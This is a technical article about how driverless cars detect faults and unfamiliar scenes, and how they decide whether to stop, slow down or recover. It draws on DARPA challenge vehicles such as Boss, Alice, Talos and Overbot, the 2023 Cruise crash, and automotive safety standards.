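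A better-known crash happened in October 2020 in Roborace, a competition for driverless electric race cars. When the stationary car of the team Acronis SIT Autonomous got permission to drive, it turned right and accelerated into a wall. A team member explained online that the steering command had become "not a number" during an earlier lap and that the steering had then locked fully to the right, even though the planned path was good and the control program was trying to steer left. This account was informal and no published investigation supports it, but it describes a well-known programming hazard.

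"Not a number", or NaN, is a special value that computers use for the result of a calculation with no meaningful answer, such as zero divided by zero. A programmer might limit the steering angle *s* to 30 degrees with two rules:

- If *s* > 30, set *s* to 30.
- If *s* < −30, set *s* to −30.

Under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN ("not a number") is false. A program that rejects a steering value *s* only if *s* < −30 or *s* > 30 will therefore pass a NaN on to the steering. A safer program accepts *s* only if *s* ≥ −30 and *s* ≤ 30, which rejects a NaN because both comparisons are false.

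Another common way of limiting a value can turn NaN into full lock. C's standard minimum and maximum functions ignore a NaN and return the other number. A program that takes the larger of *s* and −30, and then the smaller of that result and 30, produces −30 when *s* is NaN. That result would match the Roborace account, but the team member did not describe the code.

NaN also spreads, because any ordinary sum or product that includes it is NaN. A Kalman filter computes each position estimate by adding a correction to the previous one, so once one estimate is NaN, later estimates will be too, however good the new readings are. The software has to check values before they enter the filter and reset the filter if a NaN gets through.

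Infinite values can also cause problems. Talos, for example, gave a stopped car an infinite arrival time, which passes any test for "far enough away". Rejecting a bad value leaves the car without a new command, so the designers also have to decide what the car does next. Keeping the last valid steering angle is reasonable for a tenth of a second, but after that the car should brake.

### Writing down the operating limits and checking them

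Engineers can list the conditions their design depends on, even though they can't list everything that might happen to a car. In standards for automated driving, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was built for. The Princeton team wrote down three assumptions based on DARPA's rules and the 2004 race: DARPA would supply a detailed route, a drivable path would exist within the route's boundaries, and the course would be narrow and follow desert roads.

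The assumption that a drivable path exists failed when the team returned after the race. Rain had filled some of the dry lake beds and cut deep channels across the track, and someone had deliberately made one short stretch impassable. The team drove around these places by hand. A written limit protects a driverless car only if the software can check whether the condition still holds. Software can check speed, darkness or heavy rain fairly easily, but checking whether a drivable path exists is much harder.

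Some limits follow from test results. In Princeton's tests, Prospect Eleven's cameras detected a concrete block 19.5 cm high at distances up to 7.5 metres, but not at 9. Suppose the truck takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s². To stop within 7.5 metres, its speed *v* has to satisfy

0.3*v* + *v*²/10 ≤ 7.5

which gives about 7.3 m/s, or 16 mph. A designer who wants the truck to stop for such a block should make 16 mph the limit, even if the truck drives perfectly well at 25.

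A program can also check whether an assumption holds before each use. Golem 2's filter estimated the truck's heading by assuming that the truck moved in the direction its wheels pointed. This assumption is wrong when the truck slides in a turn, and at very low speed the measured direction is mostly noise. The software therefore applied the assumption only when the steering angle was below 10 degrees and the speed was at least 2.5 mph.

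Statistical assumptions are harder to check, because a single reading rarely shows that they are wrong. The Cornell team's chapter in the book by Buehler and colleagues describes a test for the team's 2005 car, Spider. The test applies *d*², the ratio used to check a satellite fix against the filter's prediction, to a series of measurements. When each measurement is of a single quantity, *d*² should average 1. If it stays well above 1, the filter is underestimating its errors.

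Cornell ran the test on data from a parking-lot drive. For single measurements, 78% to 85% of the ratios fell within a range that should contain 95%. When the team averaged 100 measurements at a time, only about 21% fell within the expected range. The team concluded that its filters were overconfident on average.

Averaging the ratios makes the error visible. If a filter's stated standard deviation is 30% too small, about 83% of single ratios still fall below the 95% limit. But the average of 100 ratios comes to about 2, whereas a correct filter's average stays between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of cases. Averaging delays detection, though. Spider's GPS receiver delivered ten fixes a second, so 100 fixes took ten seconds, in which a car at 20 mph travels 89 metres.

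Spider's race ended at mile 9. Errors in its position and attitude estimates, mostly in pitch, probably made bare ground look like an obstacle, and the car veered into a concrete wall. The filters also underestimated their own error, but nobody has established whether this contributed.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A novelty detector is a program that compares new input with the data on which engineers developed the system. In a simple version, the software reduces each camera image to a list of numbers, such as brightness and texture, and calculates the average *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ* of those numbers over the training images. For a new image with the numbers *x*, it computes

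*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

*D*² is the squared distance from the average, measured in units of the normal variation, and the software raises an alarm when it is above a threshold. More elaborate detectors use a neural network's internal values instead of brightness and texture, or measure how well a network trained on familiar images can reconstruct a new image.

The detector's threshold is hard to set because unfamiliar scenes are rare. If the detector flags 1% of ordinary images and the camera takes 20 images a second, it raises 12 false alarms a minute. Suppose one image in 100,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 90% of those. Then only about one alarm in 1,100 is real, so the car can't stop for each one. It can instead slow down, rely more on other sensors, or wait until several images in a row look unfamiliar.

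Golem 2 carried a close relative of such a detector. Its camera system, built by the company Mobileye, learned the look of desert tracks from 200 images of the 2004 course and rated its own confidence in every frame. It was meant to report low confidence when it could not find the path, so that the truck could slow down. A person checked its output on three difficult clips of 1,000 frames each:

| Clip | Frames with low confidence | Errors in the other frames |
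|---|---|---|
| Fairly straight, wide track | 0% | 0.5% |
| Uneven ground and a dry river ditch | 8% | 2% |
| Winding mountain pass | 0% | 4% |

An error meant that the system placed the edge of the path more than 30 cm from its true position about 6 metres ahead. The system made the most errors on the mountain pass and never reported low confidence there. It based its confidence rating on how cleanly it could separate the path from its surroundings and how far ahead it could follow the path, so a clean separation got a high rating even when it was in the wrong place.

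Later detectors based on neural networks have made similar mistakes. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2019). The networks rated the house numbers as more probable than photographs like those they were trained on. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many detectors and found that none was best on every set of images. Most did considerably worse when familiar objects appeared in an unfamiliar style or with image noise. A car using such a detector could raise false alarms on an ordinary road in unusual light.

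A detector can also miss conditions that differ only in ways its designers didn't measure. Golem 2's software defined an obstacle by changes in ground height, and Mason and colleagues acknowledge that this definition doesn't cover water or marshy ground. Suppose a novelty detector measured only height and roughness. A flooded lake bed is as flat and smooth as a dry one, so *D*² would be small and the detector would classify the water as familiar ground. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the detector would then flag the dry lake bed just as often. The designers would have to anticipate water and add a measurement that distinguishes it from dry ground.

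## Choosing between stopping, slowing and carrying on

When the software detects a fault, or a scene it may be misreading, it has to choose whether the car carries on, slows down, pulls over, stops in its lane or brakes hard. What the car does when it can no longer drive normally is called a fallback. The fallback should end in what standards call a minimal risk condition, roughly a stable stop that leaves as little danger as the situation allows.

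### What each response requires

| Response | What the car must still be able to do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on at the same speed | Everything that speed requires, with a spare doing the failed part's work | The spare covers less than the designers assumed |
| Slow down and keep driving | Detect obstacles within a shorter stopping distance, know its position, steer and brake | The fault is worse than the software has registered |
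| Pull over | All of the above, plus detect traffic beside and behind it and find a free place | The car moves into a space that its sensors cover poorly |
| Stop in lane | Follow the lane for several seconds and brake steadily | Traffic runs into the car, or the car blocks the way |
| Brake hard | Brake, and hold the steering roughly steady | The driver behind has too little time to react |

Pulling over is harder for a damaged car than stopping in its lane. A car that has lost its rear and side sensors, for example, can't check the lane it would have to cross.

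How hard a car should brake also depends on what still works. At 30 mph, a car needs about 45 metres to stop at a gentle 2 m/s², and about 11 metres at 8 m/s². If it can no longer detect the lane on a bend with a radius of 100 metres and drives straight on, the gentle stop leaves it about 10 metres off its line, either off the road or in the oncoming lane. The hard stop leaves it about 60 cm off. A car that can still follow the bend should usually brake gently, for the sake of the traffic behind it.

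### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system goes into a harmless state when part of it fails. Team Overbot's *Technical paper required by the rules of the DARPA Grand Challenge Competition* (2003) describes a fail-safe brake. The hard emergency stop cut power to the engine, the computers and the motors that moved the controls. A relay then connected the brake motor to a battery, and the motor turned a screw that pushed the brakes fully on. The brakes could not push the screw back, so they stayed on without current. A milder stop left the computers running, so the vehicle could steer within limits while it braked hard.

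Overbot's software worked on the same principle. A watchdog program monitored all the others, and if any of them failed, the whole system shut down and restarted. This design is easy to reason about, but the system's failure rate is the sum of the failure rates of all its programs. If ten programs each fail on average once in 100 hours, one of them fails about every ten hours. The chance of driving for ten hours without a forced stop is then about 37%.

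Overbot's 2005 qualifying runs show how unwanted stops can hurt a vehicle's performance. *2005 National Qualification Event recap* (Nagle, 2005) reports that the vehicle halted on open ground in its first run because someone had unplugged a laptop without closing its connection to the control computer. The connection timed out an hour later, which brought down the driving software. In the second run, a relay apparently shut off the engine unnecessarily. In the fourth, a momentary network error triggered a shutdown and restart, and another check then prevented the vehicle from resuming. DARPA eliminated Overbot after its fifth run.

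Nagle reports no crash in any of the five runs, so the vehicle failed safely, but it never reached the race. He blamed too little testing. Before the final run, the team changed the software so that errors no longer forced a restart, which suggests the team had also come to find the all-or-nothing rule too strict.

A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, though perhaps less capably. An aircraft needs this more than a car does because, as Cremean points out, it can't stop in mid-air while its computers work out what to do. A car may need it for only a few seconds. If a car five metres long has a fault just as it drives onto a railway crossing 15 metres wide, it has to travel 20 metres to get clear, which takes about six seconds at 7 mph.

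For those six seconds, the car needs working steering, brakes, power and a computer, plus enough sensor data to avoid whatever is on the far side. Waymo and other robotaxi companies therefore fit backup steering, backup brakes and a second computer that can stop the car. These backups need separate wiring and power, or they can fail together, as RASCAL's sensors apparently did because of their USB hubs.

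### How fast a car can go on what it can see

A car that slows down after a fault needs a definite speed to slow to. If *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, *a* the braking deceleration and *d* the distance over which it can reliably detect an obstacle, it can stop in time when

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the braking distance. Solving for the highest speed gives

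*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

This example assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², which is firm but possible on a reasonable dirt road. With 35 metres of sight, *v* is 14.9 m/s (about 33 mph), but with 3 metres it is only 3.3 m/s (about 7 mph). The table also shows what happens if the delay doubles or if loose gravel halves the braking.

| Distance the car can see | 0.5 s delay, 4 m/s² | 1 s delay, 4 m/s² | 0.5 s delay, 2 m/s² |
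|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 7 mph | 5 mph | 6 mph |
| 35 m | 33 mph | 30 mph | 24 mph |
| 50 m | 40 mph | 37 mph | 29 mph |

The delay matters most at short range, because the car uses up much of its 3 metres before the brakes act, but braking matters more at long range. So a car that has lost its long-range sensors gains a good deal from faster software, while a car that can see far ahead gains more from knowing how slippery the road is.

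The formula assumes a stationary obstacle. If another car is approaching on a single track and both have to stop, each can safely use only half the distance between them. With the first column's values, 35 metres then allows a speed of 22 mph. A downhill slope also reduces braking, since part of the brakes' force has to counter gravity.

The distances of 35 and 3 metres come from Murray's account of the lidars still working on Caltech's van, Alice, after its mid-range units failed. The 35-metre figure is uncertain because Cremean gives 50 metres for the long-range lidar and 35 for a roof unit, which appears to be one of the two that Caltech's wiki page lists as mid-range. In August 2005, six weeks before the race, Murray and colleagues had the long-range lidar pointing about 65 metres ahead, so the team evidently changed the angles more than once.

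Neither 33 nor 40 mph was a safe speed for Alice in that state, so the doubt matters less than it seems. Between the areas its two lidars covered, the van relied on a map that was only as accurate as its position estimate. When the position is uncertain, *d* has to be the distance over which the car can still detect obstacles directly, which for lidar was 3 metres. Alice hit the concrete barrier at 14 mph, about twice the speed that 3 metres allows, and would have needed 8 metres to stop.

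### Three race cars and their rules for stopping

Team Overbot based its main rule on stopping distance. The 2003 paper states that the vehicle would not "out-drive" its stopping distance and needed good lidar measurements of the ground out to that distance. The vehicle would also slow down on rough ground, during GPS outages and when a component overheated.

By 2005 the rule had become part of the steering program. Every tenth of a second, as Team Overbot explains, the software chose a path, typically 10 to 25 metres long, that it had found clear of obstacles. It capped the speed so that the vehicle could stop before the path ended. Normally a new path replaced the old one long before then. If no new path came, the vehicle braked along the old one. The lidar sat on a tilting mount and usually pointed at the ground one and a half to two stopping distances ahead. When its data was poor, the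 vehicle stopped and swept the lidar up and down to build a better picture.

The team assumed braking of only 0.25 *g*, about 2.5 m/s², including the effect of slopes. With a delay of half a second, the car could then travel at about 13 mph with 10 metres of clear path ahead, or about 22 mph with 25 metres. To finish the 2005 course within the time limit, a car had to average just over 13 mph, so Overbot could have finished in time only if it seldom stopped and mostly had more than 10 metres of clear path ahead. The team expected other cars to go faster and some of them to crash as a result. Several did leave the road, but Stanley, which won at an average of 19 mph, also slowed when it could not see far enough.

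The planner on Talos, MIT's car in the 2007 race, applied much the same idea to city streets. It picked random points ahead, joined them into a tree of paths that the car could physically drive, then checked the branches against a map of obstacles and lanes. According to Fletcher and colleagues, every branch ended at a place where the car could stop. The car therefore drove slowly when the tree was short, and if something blocked its chosen path, it could switch to another branch and stop there.

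Talos's software also limited where the car could stop. It marked some areas as restricted, such as the strip of road beside a parked car where Talos would have to cross the lane boundary slightly. The planner could use a restricted area only if the car could stop in an unrestricted place further on. Human drivers apply a similar rule when they wait to enter a junction until there is room on the far side. This is a simple way to avoid a bad stop, because the car checks for a place to stop before anything has gone wrong.

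The weakness was the assumption that a safe stopping place would stay safe until the car got there. From 5 m/s, with the same half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², Talos would take 1.75 seconds to stop. A car moving towards it at 2 m/s would cover 3.5 metres in that time, but Talos's software treated anything that slow as a fixed obstacle. This is roughly what happened in the collision with Caroline. A planner can guarantee a stop without contact only if its assumptions about how others move are right.

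Caltech chose a different priority for Alice. One of Murray's slides gives the supervisory controller the instruction "Always maintain forward progress", and another states that the van had to be able to operate in a degraded mode. The controller worked above the mapping and planning programs. It checked from time to time whether their assumptions still held, and changed the van's behaviour when they did not. Two of the strategies that Cremean describes deal with obstacles:

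- Slow Advance applied when the planned path suddenly ran through an obstacle that had not been there before. It capped the van's speed at a low value while the sensors took another look. If the obstacle remained, the planner steered round it, stopped in front of it or reported failure, which made the van brake harder.
- Lone Ranger applied when the van had stopped and its only path still went through the obstacle. The van then tried to push through, and reversed if it could not.

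Pushing slowly ahead made sense in the desert races. Most sudden obstacles there were bushes, dust or errors in the map, and a car that gave up at each one would never have finished. A slow push also tested whether the obstacle was solid, which no lidar of the time could do. But this was reasonable only because DARPA kept people off the course, whereas on a city street the obstacle might be a person.

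Caltech's van, Alice, was also designed to stop in some situations. Murray and colleagues describe a rule that it should stop abruptly if neither of its two planning programs could find a passable path, and any program on the van could request a pause. They asked for "safe operation that avoids irreparable damage, with variable safety factor", so the team could take more risk when it chose to. By the qualifying event, Alice had driven itself more than 300 miles in the desert, with people aboard for at least some of that distance, and its longest uninterrupted run was about 25 miles.

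In its last minutes, according to its log, Alice made a Slow Advance through some false obstacles, pushed through them briefly as Lone Ranger, and then stopped to let its position estimate settle. Slow Advance came on again after the van set off, but by then it was moving too fast to avoid the barrier. The controller reacted to each symptom as it appeared, but it had no rule for lowering the top speed when two lidars were lost.

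Capping Alice's speed at about 7 mph whenever its mid-range lidars were out and its position was uncertain would have covered this case. The cap could only have been temporary, because Alice would have needed nearly 19 hours to drive the whole course at that speed.

The three vehicles differed in too many ways for their results to show which rule was best. Overbot never qualified, Alice crashed after about 8 miles, and Talos finished fourth with two low-speed collisions. Overbot's speed rule has the clearest logic, and nothing in the vehicle's record is evidence against it, because false alarms and software faults caused the stops. But the rule also has the least evidence in its favor, because Overbot never drove the desert course.

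### When a stop makes things worse

Some engineers treat stopping as the safest default, for good reasons. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so slowing from 30 to 10 mph removes almost nine tenths of it. Once stopped, the car can stay where it is without a correct map, position estimate or prediction, which matters because the software that would decide whether it can carry on may itself be part of the fault. Stopping is also easier to test than many degraded modes, each with its own combination of missing sensors.

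The opposing view is that stopping removes only the car's own kinetic energy, and other vehicles can still hit it. On a 30 mph street, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 35 metres to avoid a stationary car ahead, and can usually stop in time. At 65 mph the same driver needs about 114 metres. On an unlit road with dipped headlights, the driver may not see a dark car until much closer than that.

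Some places are much worse to stop in than others. A loaded freight train can need a mile to stop, so a car that halts on a level crossing depends on someone warning the train driver in time. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may harm people elsewhere by delaying the crew. San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 of dozens of cases in which robotaxis got in its way, and groups of robotaxis have since stalled together.

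The 2007 collision between Skynet and Talos was a milder example, since it was partly caused by Skynet stopping needlessly in an intersection. In the desert races, stopping had almost no consequence except lost time, because DARPA controlled the traffic. Those races therefore make stopping look safer than it is on a public road.

The two sides mostly disagree about how long the car will stand there and how reliable its remaining sensors are. Suppose help takes 20 minutes to reach a car stopped in its lane, while creeping to a lay-by would take 30 seconds. Standing exposes the car to danger for 40 times as long, so if the possible crashes are equally serious, creeping is the better choice unless it is more than 40 times as dangerous per minute. It probably isn't that dangerous with a failed side camera, but it easily could be with no working obstacle sensors on a street full of people.

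Always stopping after a failure, or always carrying on, will sometimes be wrong. A better design chooses a response that the parts still working can carry out, and takes into account where the car would stop. That choice depends on the software's estimate of what is around the car, which can also be wrong.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

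Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers commissioned to examine the car's data, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over and clear the lane after that kind of collision. Its left-side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs after the impact, and the software briefly detected them but never classified them as part of a person or tracked them.

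Each step makes some sense given that mistaken assessment. A car blocking a traffic lane after a light knock on the side is a hazard, and critics of stopping in a live lane would want it to pull over. The fault was that the car moved off without good evidence that the space around and underneath it was clear. Alice's restart was similar, in that the van drove off because a check had wrongly shown that its position was settled.

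Moving off after a collision requires a different standard of proof from ordinary driving. The car should move only if the chance that someone is under or against it is smaller than the harm of staying put divided by the harm of driving over or dragging that person. If driving over or dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a few minutes, the car should stay put unless that chance is below 0.01%. Few sensor systems can establish that for the area beneath a car, which roof-mounted sensors can't see. If the sensors tracked a person until just before the impact and then lost them, that person is more likely to be under the car than gone.

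California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation three weeks after the crash, partly because officials believed that the company had not at first told them about the dragging. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay in place after such a collision. The company estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

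A drawback of the new rule is that a car that has only been scraped may now stand in a live lane until someone checks it. That still seems better than risking a wrong move, because a company can send someone to move a stationary car but can't undo an injury.

### What the standards require

The term "minimal risk condition" is common largely because of SAE J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. Its 2021 edition describes the condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3, a person has to be ready to take over when the system prompts them. At levels 4 and 5, the system has to reach the minimal risk condition without help. Under J3016, this can mean anything from stopping in the current lane to driving back to the depot.

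However, J3016 only defines terms and sets no test for cars. It gives no maximum time or braking limit, and it doesn't list places where a car must not stop.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, is more specific. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver stands by, and an amendment later raised the maximum speed it allows from 60 to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must wait at least ten seconds before it starts a "minimal risk manoeuvre", though in a severe failure it can start at once. The car then turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally in its lane, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s², the same braking as in the safe-speed calculation. The United States has not adopted the regulation.

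A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft requires a system without a standby driver to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. It also calls for a safety case from the manufacturer, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum had planned to vote on the draft in June 2026. UN regulations take at least six months to come into force, so even on that schedule this one would not be binding before about January 2027.

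The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has divided the subject among several documents, which are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them:

- ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics. Designers have to define a safe state for each dangerous fault. If the vehicle can't reach that state quickly enough, they have to specify an emergency mode that keeps it under control until it can. This is the standard's version of fail-operational design.
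- ISO 23793-1, published in 2024, deals with minimal risk manoeuvres directly. It separates a straight stop, for a car that can brake but not follow its lane, from a stop within the lane. ISO planned a further part for stops on the road shoulder.
- ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of automated driving systems as a whole, including their fallbacks. It is a technical specification, a type of document that ISO issues while a field is still developing.

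Under J3016's definition, Cruise's robotaxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition when it dragged the woman. The car had already stopped once, and the definition includes no rule for when a car should stay where it has stopped instead of moving to a better place.

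## Getting a stopped car moving again

A harmless stop can still end a robot car's run. In the 2004 DARPA race, SciAutonics I left the route at mile 0.75. DARPA reports that the vehicle then stood still for 90 minutes, searching for the route with its sensors without finding it. DARPA doesn't say why the search failed, but a parked car's sensors keep measuring the same ground, so if the first readings didn't show the route, later ones probably wouldn't either.

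Two other vehicles in the same race did move again after stopping, but their runs still ended. Officials paused Digital Auto Drive's vehicle at mile 6 to let a wrecker through, and when it set off again, a football-sized rock stopped it permanently. The other, TerraMax, kept backing away from bushes. DARPA's technical evaluators praised a set of 20 backing manoeuvres for a large vehicle, presumably this one. But backing up doesn't help much if the software still classifies the same bush as an obstacle when the truck comes forward again. A recovery procedure has to change something that matters between attempts, such as the car's view, its route, its map or the rules it follows.

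### Boss's recovery levels

Boss, the winner in 2007, has the best-documented recovery procedure. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes how the software drove from one short-range goal to the next and kept a recovery level, a number that was zero in normal driving. A goal failed if the planner found no path to it or if the car got less than 10 metres closer in 90 seconds. The team's experiments suggested that 90 seconds was the longest delay to expect in practice.

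Let *R* be the current level and *M* a remembered one. The software then followed two rules:

- After a success, it stored *R* as *M* and set *R* to zero.
- After a failure, it set *R* to one more than the larger of *M* and *R*.

Higher levels allowed riskier recovery goals, usually ones further from the car or from the original goal. Once the car reached one recovery goal, it went straight back to normal driving. The team chose this to keep the program simple, because a complicated recovery system would have introduced its own bugs.

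Boss's software chose recovery goals without using obstacle data. Urmson and colleagues explain in their 2009 article that false obstacles, which might have caused the failure, therefore couldn't affect the choice. The planner that drove the car to the goal still avoided every obstacle on the map and kept the speed to 15 mph or less. So the recovery levels mainly changed where the car was allowed to go.

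The goals also depended on the setting:

- On a road, they lay ahead in the same lane, then behind the car, and then in the opposite direction by way of a U-turn.
- At an intersection, the software first tried the same exit again, but let the planner use the whole intersection instead of one smooth curve. This often solved the problem when a turn was too tight to make in one movement. If it failed, the software marked that way as blocked and tried other exits that led to the destination. Only when those ran out did it choose goals outside the intersection and the roads.
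- In a parking area, the goals formed a triangular pattern around the original one, so that the car looked at the same spot from several angles. DARPA had guaranteed that the parking space would be empty, so for a space the software repeated the pattern indefinitely at slightly different angles. For an exit, it tried the other exits and then any point on the road beyond.

If all of this failed, the software searched outwards along the road network for goals that the car could approach by any path. A separate program ran in parallel and followed a much simpler rule. If the car had not moved at least 1 metre in five minutes, the program picked a random nearby goal, ahead or behind, and afterwards treated the car as if it had just started up. It slightly favoured goals ahead, so a car relying on it would still make progress. SciAutonics I stood still long enough to trigger such a rule 18 times.

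### One blocked lane, level by level

Suppose Boss is on a road with one lane each way, and its map shows an obstacle across its lane. The first forward goal lay 20 metres ahead, enough to get past a stopped car, and each later one was 10 metres further, up to the 40 metres that the sensors covered in detail. Numbering the levels by the published rules gives this sequence:

| Level | What the software tries | Result |
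|---|---|---|
| 0 | Following the lane as usual | No path |
| 1 | A goal 20 m ahead in the lane | Fails |
| 2 | A goal 30 m ahead | Fails |
| 3 | A goal 40 m ahead | Fails |
| 4 | A goal 10 m behind the car | Succeeds, so the level returns to 0 and the software remembers 4 |
| 0 | Following the lane as usual | No path |
| 5 to 7 | The three forward goals again, shifted by less than 5 m | All fail |
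| 8 | A U-turn into the opposite lane | Succeeds, and the car takes another route |

Reversing 10 metres at level 4 counts as a success, even if the lane is still blocked. Without the remembered level, the software would then start again at level 1 and repeat the same four attempts for ever. Once the car completes a normal goal, the software stores a zero, so it starts from the lowest level at the next obstacle. In the 2009 article's slightly different account, the software goes back to the remembered level instead of the one above it.

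A one-way road has no opposite lane for a U-turn, so the software kept placing goals further ahead, without limit, and dropped the requirement to stay near the lane.

### Remembering a blocked road

After the U-turn, the route planner has to avoid the blocked road without writing it off, because the obstacle may go away or may never have existed. Boss's software added a penalty to any route through the blockage and let it decay:

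*c* = *p* × 2^(−*a*/*h*)

Here *p* is the starting penalty, *a* is the time since the car last observed the blockage, and *h* is the time the penalty takes to halve. Suppose *p* is 1,600 seconds of driving time, *h* is five minutes, and the detour adds 200 seconds. After 15 minutes the penalty has halved three times, to the same 200 seconds, and the car will soon go back to look at the blockage.

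The team preferred halving the penalty to reducing it steadily because the sensors might register one barrier as several. If the software counted a barrier four times, the penalty would start at 6,400 seconds and fall to 200 after 25 minutes. A steady decline that took 15 minutes for a single count would take 66 minutes for four. With either method, a car could waste time on repeated visits to a road that never reopened, so the team suggested lengthening *h* after each visit.

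Sometimes the planner couldn't find a way through even though the obstacle map showed no complete blockage. The car couldn't later observe that a blockage recorded for this reason had cleared, so the software deleted these records when the car reached its next checkpoint.

### What happened in 2007

In the final, Boss's software went into recovery 17 times, about once every 3 miles. The first level of recovery solved 14 of these problems, mostly without any behaviour a spectator would have noticed. The 17 recoveries took 11 minutes of a run of 4 hours and 10 minutes, and the three that went beyond the first level took more than half of those 11 minutes.

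Boss's worst mistakes were two needless U-turns, which added 2 miles. Before one of them, Boss was waiting behind another vehicle at a stop line and didn't move when that vehicle pulled away. To save time, its planner checked whether a goal was occupied before searching for a path, but a bug kept it from updating the list of moving vehicles first. Every new attempt failed because the list still showed the departed car at the goal. The recovery software eventually chose a U-turn, which led to a detour of 2.7 km (1.7 miles).

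Six or more failures in a row were no stronger evidence of a blocked lane than one, because they all came from the same stale list. Comparing that list with the latest sensor readings before the U-turn could have exposed the error. Still, the system did what the team had built it to do and got the car moving again despite a bug that nobody knew about. This added perhaps 8 or 9 minutes of driving, less than half of Boss's winning margin.

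Other recoveries depended partly on luck. While passing an oncoming robot, Boss wrongly estimated which way that robot's chase vehicle was pointing and swerved towards a concrete barrier. DARPA then paused the whole course, which left Boss too close to the barrier for its planner to find a safe path. Boss turned its wheels for about a minute, hardly moving, until its position estimate shifted sideways by about 2 cm, just enough for the planner to find one.

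A recovery system can also cause trouble, as happened in Boss's qualifying runs. In one run, Boss came up behind two parked cars, and overcautious settings made the gap look too small. A bug then placed the recovery goal about 30 metres behind Boss, which reversed towards it until DARPA paused the car. In another run, on a course designed to test merging with traffic, wrongly drawn lanes led the software to predict that other vehicles were about to enter Boss's lane. Boss stopped for about 20 seconds, went into recovery and drove over the centre line for a while.

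Nobody reported a collision caused by any of the 17 recoveries in the final. That is encouraging but weak evidence that recoveries are safe, because even if one in ten led to a collision, there would be a 17% chance of seeing none in 17 recoveries.

### Skynet and Talos

Cornell's Skynet followed a fixed order of steps when it was blocked, according to Fletcher and colleagues. The software first confirmed the blockage over several planning cycles, to rule out a brief tracking error. It then reversed or looked for another route. If there was none, it cleared its obstacle map and built a new one. If the way was still blocked, it widened the lane boundaries and finally began to ignore obstacles, starting with the smallest. The whole sequence took several minutes. The main difference from Boss is that Skynet could eventually drive at something its sensors still detected.

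MIT's Talos relaxed its driving restrictions sooner. After 10 seconds without progress behind a stationary vehicle, it could overtake if DARPA's rules allowed it. The software then stopped requiring the car to follow the centre of its lane, marked both its own lane and the oncoming one as drivable, checked for oncoming traffic and planned a path round the vehicle. When Talos made no progress at an intersection, the software could also allow it to drive on ground beside the lane, though it still penalised paths that did so.

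From the start, Talos assigned a path cost to small hazards on the road surface instead of treating them as impassable. Leonard explains in *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* that the hazard map kept the steepest slope ever measured in each cell, so a false kerb or pothole could stay there indefinitely. Banning such cells might have trapped the car for good, whereas with a cost, the worst result of a false hazard was an unnecessary swerve. The drawback was that Talos could drive over a real kerb if every other path had a higher cost. This is reasonable for objects that a car can cross without much harm, and the team used the approach only for those.

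A 10-second wait suited a race without traffic lights, but on a city street, a car that stopped waiting after 10 seconds would try to overtake the queue at most red lights. If a vehicle blocked Boss's exit from an intersection, its software waited 15 seconds before looking for another route. If every car at a four-way stop stayed still, Boss waited 10 seconds and then went first, at no more than 5 mph. It could not cancel the crossing after starting, so it relied on its obstacle avoidance if another car set off too.

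Overtaking a real obstacle can go wrong, as it did for Skynet about an hour into the final. Skynet was queuing behind Knight Rider, which was stuck at an intersection. With three vehicles ahead of it, Skynet was far enough from the intersection for the rules to permit overtaking, so it pulled out. Another robot, XAV-250, then turned out of the cross street into the lane Skynet was using, and DARPA paused both. Skynet couldn't get back into its own lane. When the University of Pennsylvania's Ben came towards it from the same cross street, Skynet pulled over to the kerb, still on the wrong side of the road, and waited.

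Skynet had followed the rules and correctly determined that the queue wasn't moving, but it had not made sure it could finish the manoeuvre or return to its lane.

### What to check before relaxing a rule

Relaxing a rule frees a car stopped by a false obstacle, but it removes a safeguard if the obstacle is real. The problem with relaxing rules in a fixed sequence is that the car takes the later steps when there is stronger evidence that the obstacle is real.

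Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all blockages are false when the car first stops. The software clears its map and looks again from a new position. A false obstacle disappears in 90% of cases, while the sensors miss a real one in 1%. If the obstacle has disappeared, the chance that it was real is 0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 1.1%. If it is still there, the chance that it is real has risen from 50% to 91%. Skynet's software would begin to ignore obstacles only if the obstacle was still there.

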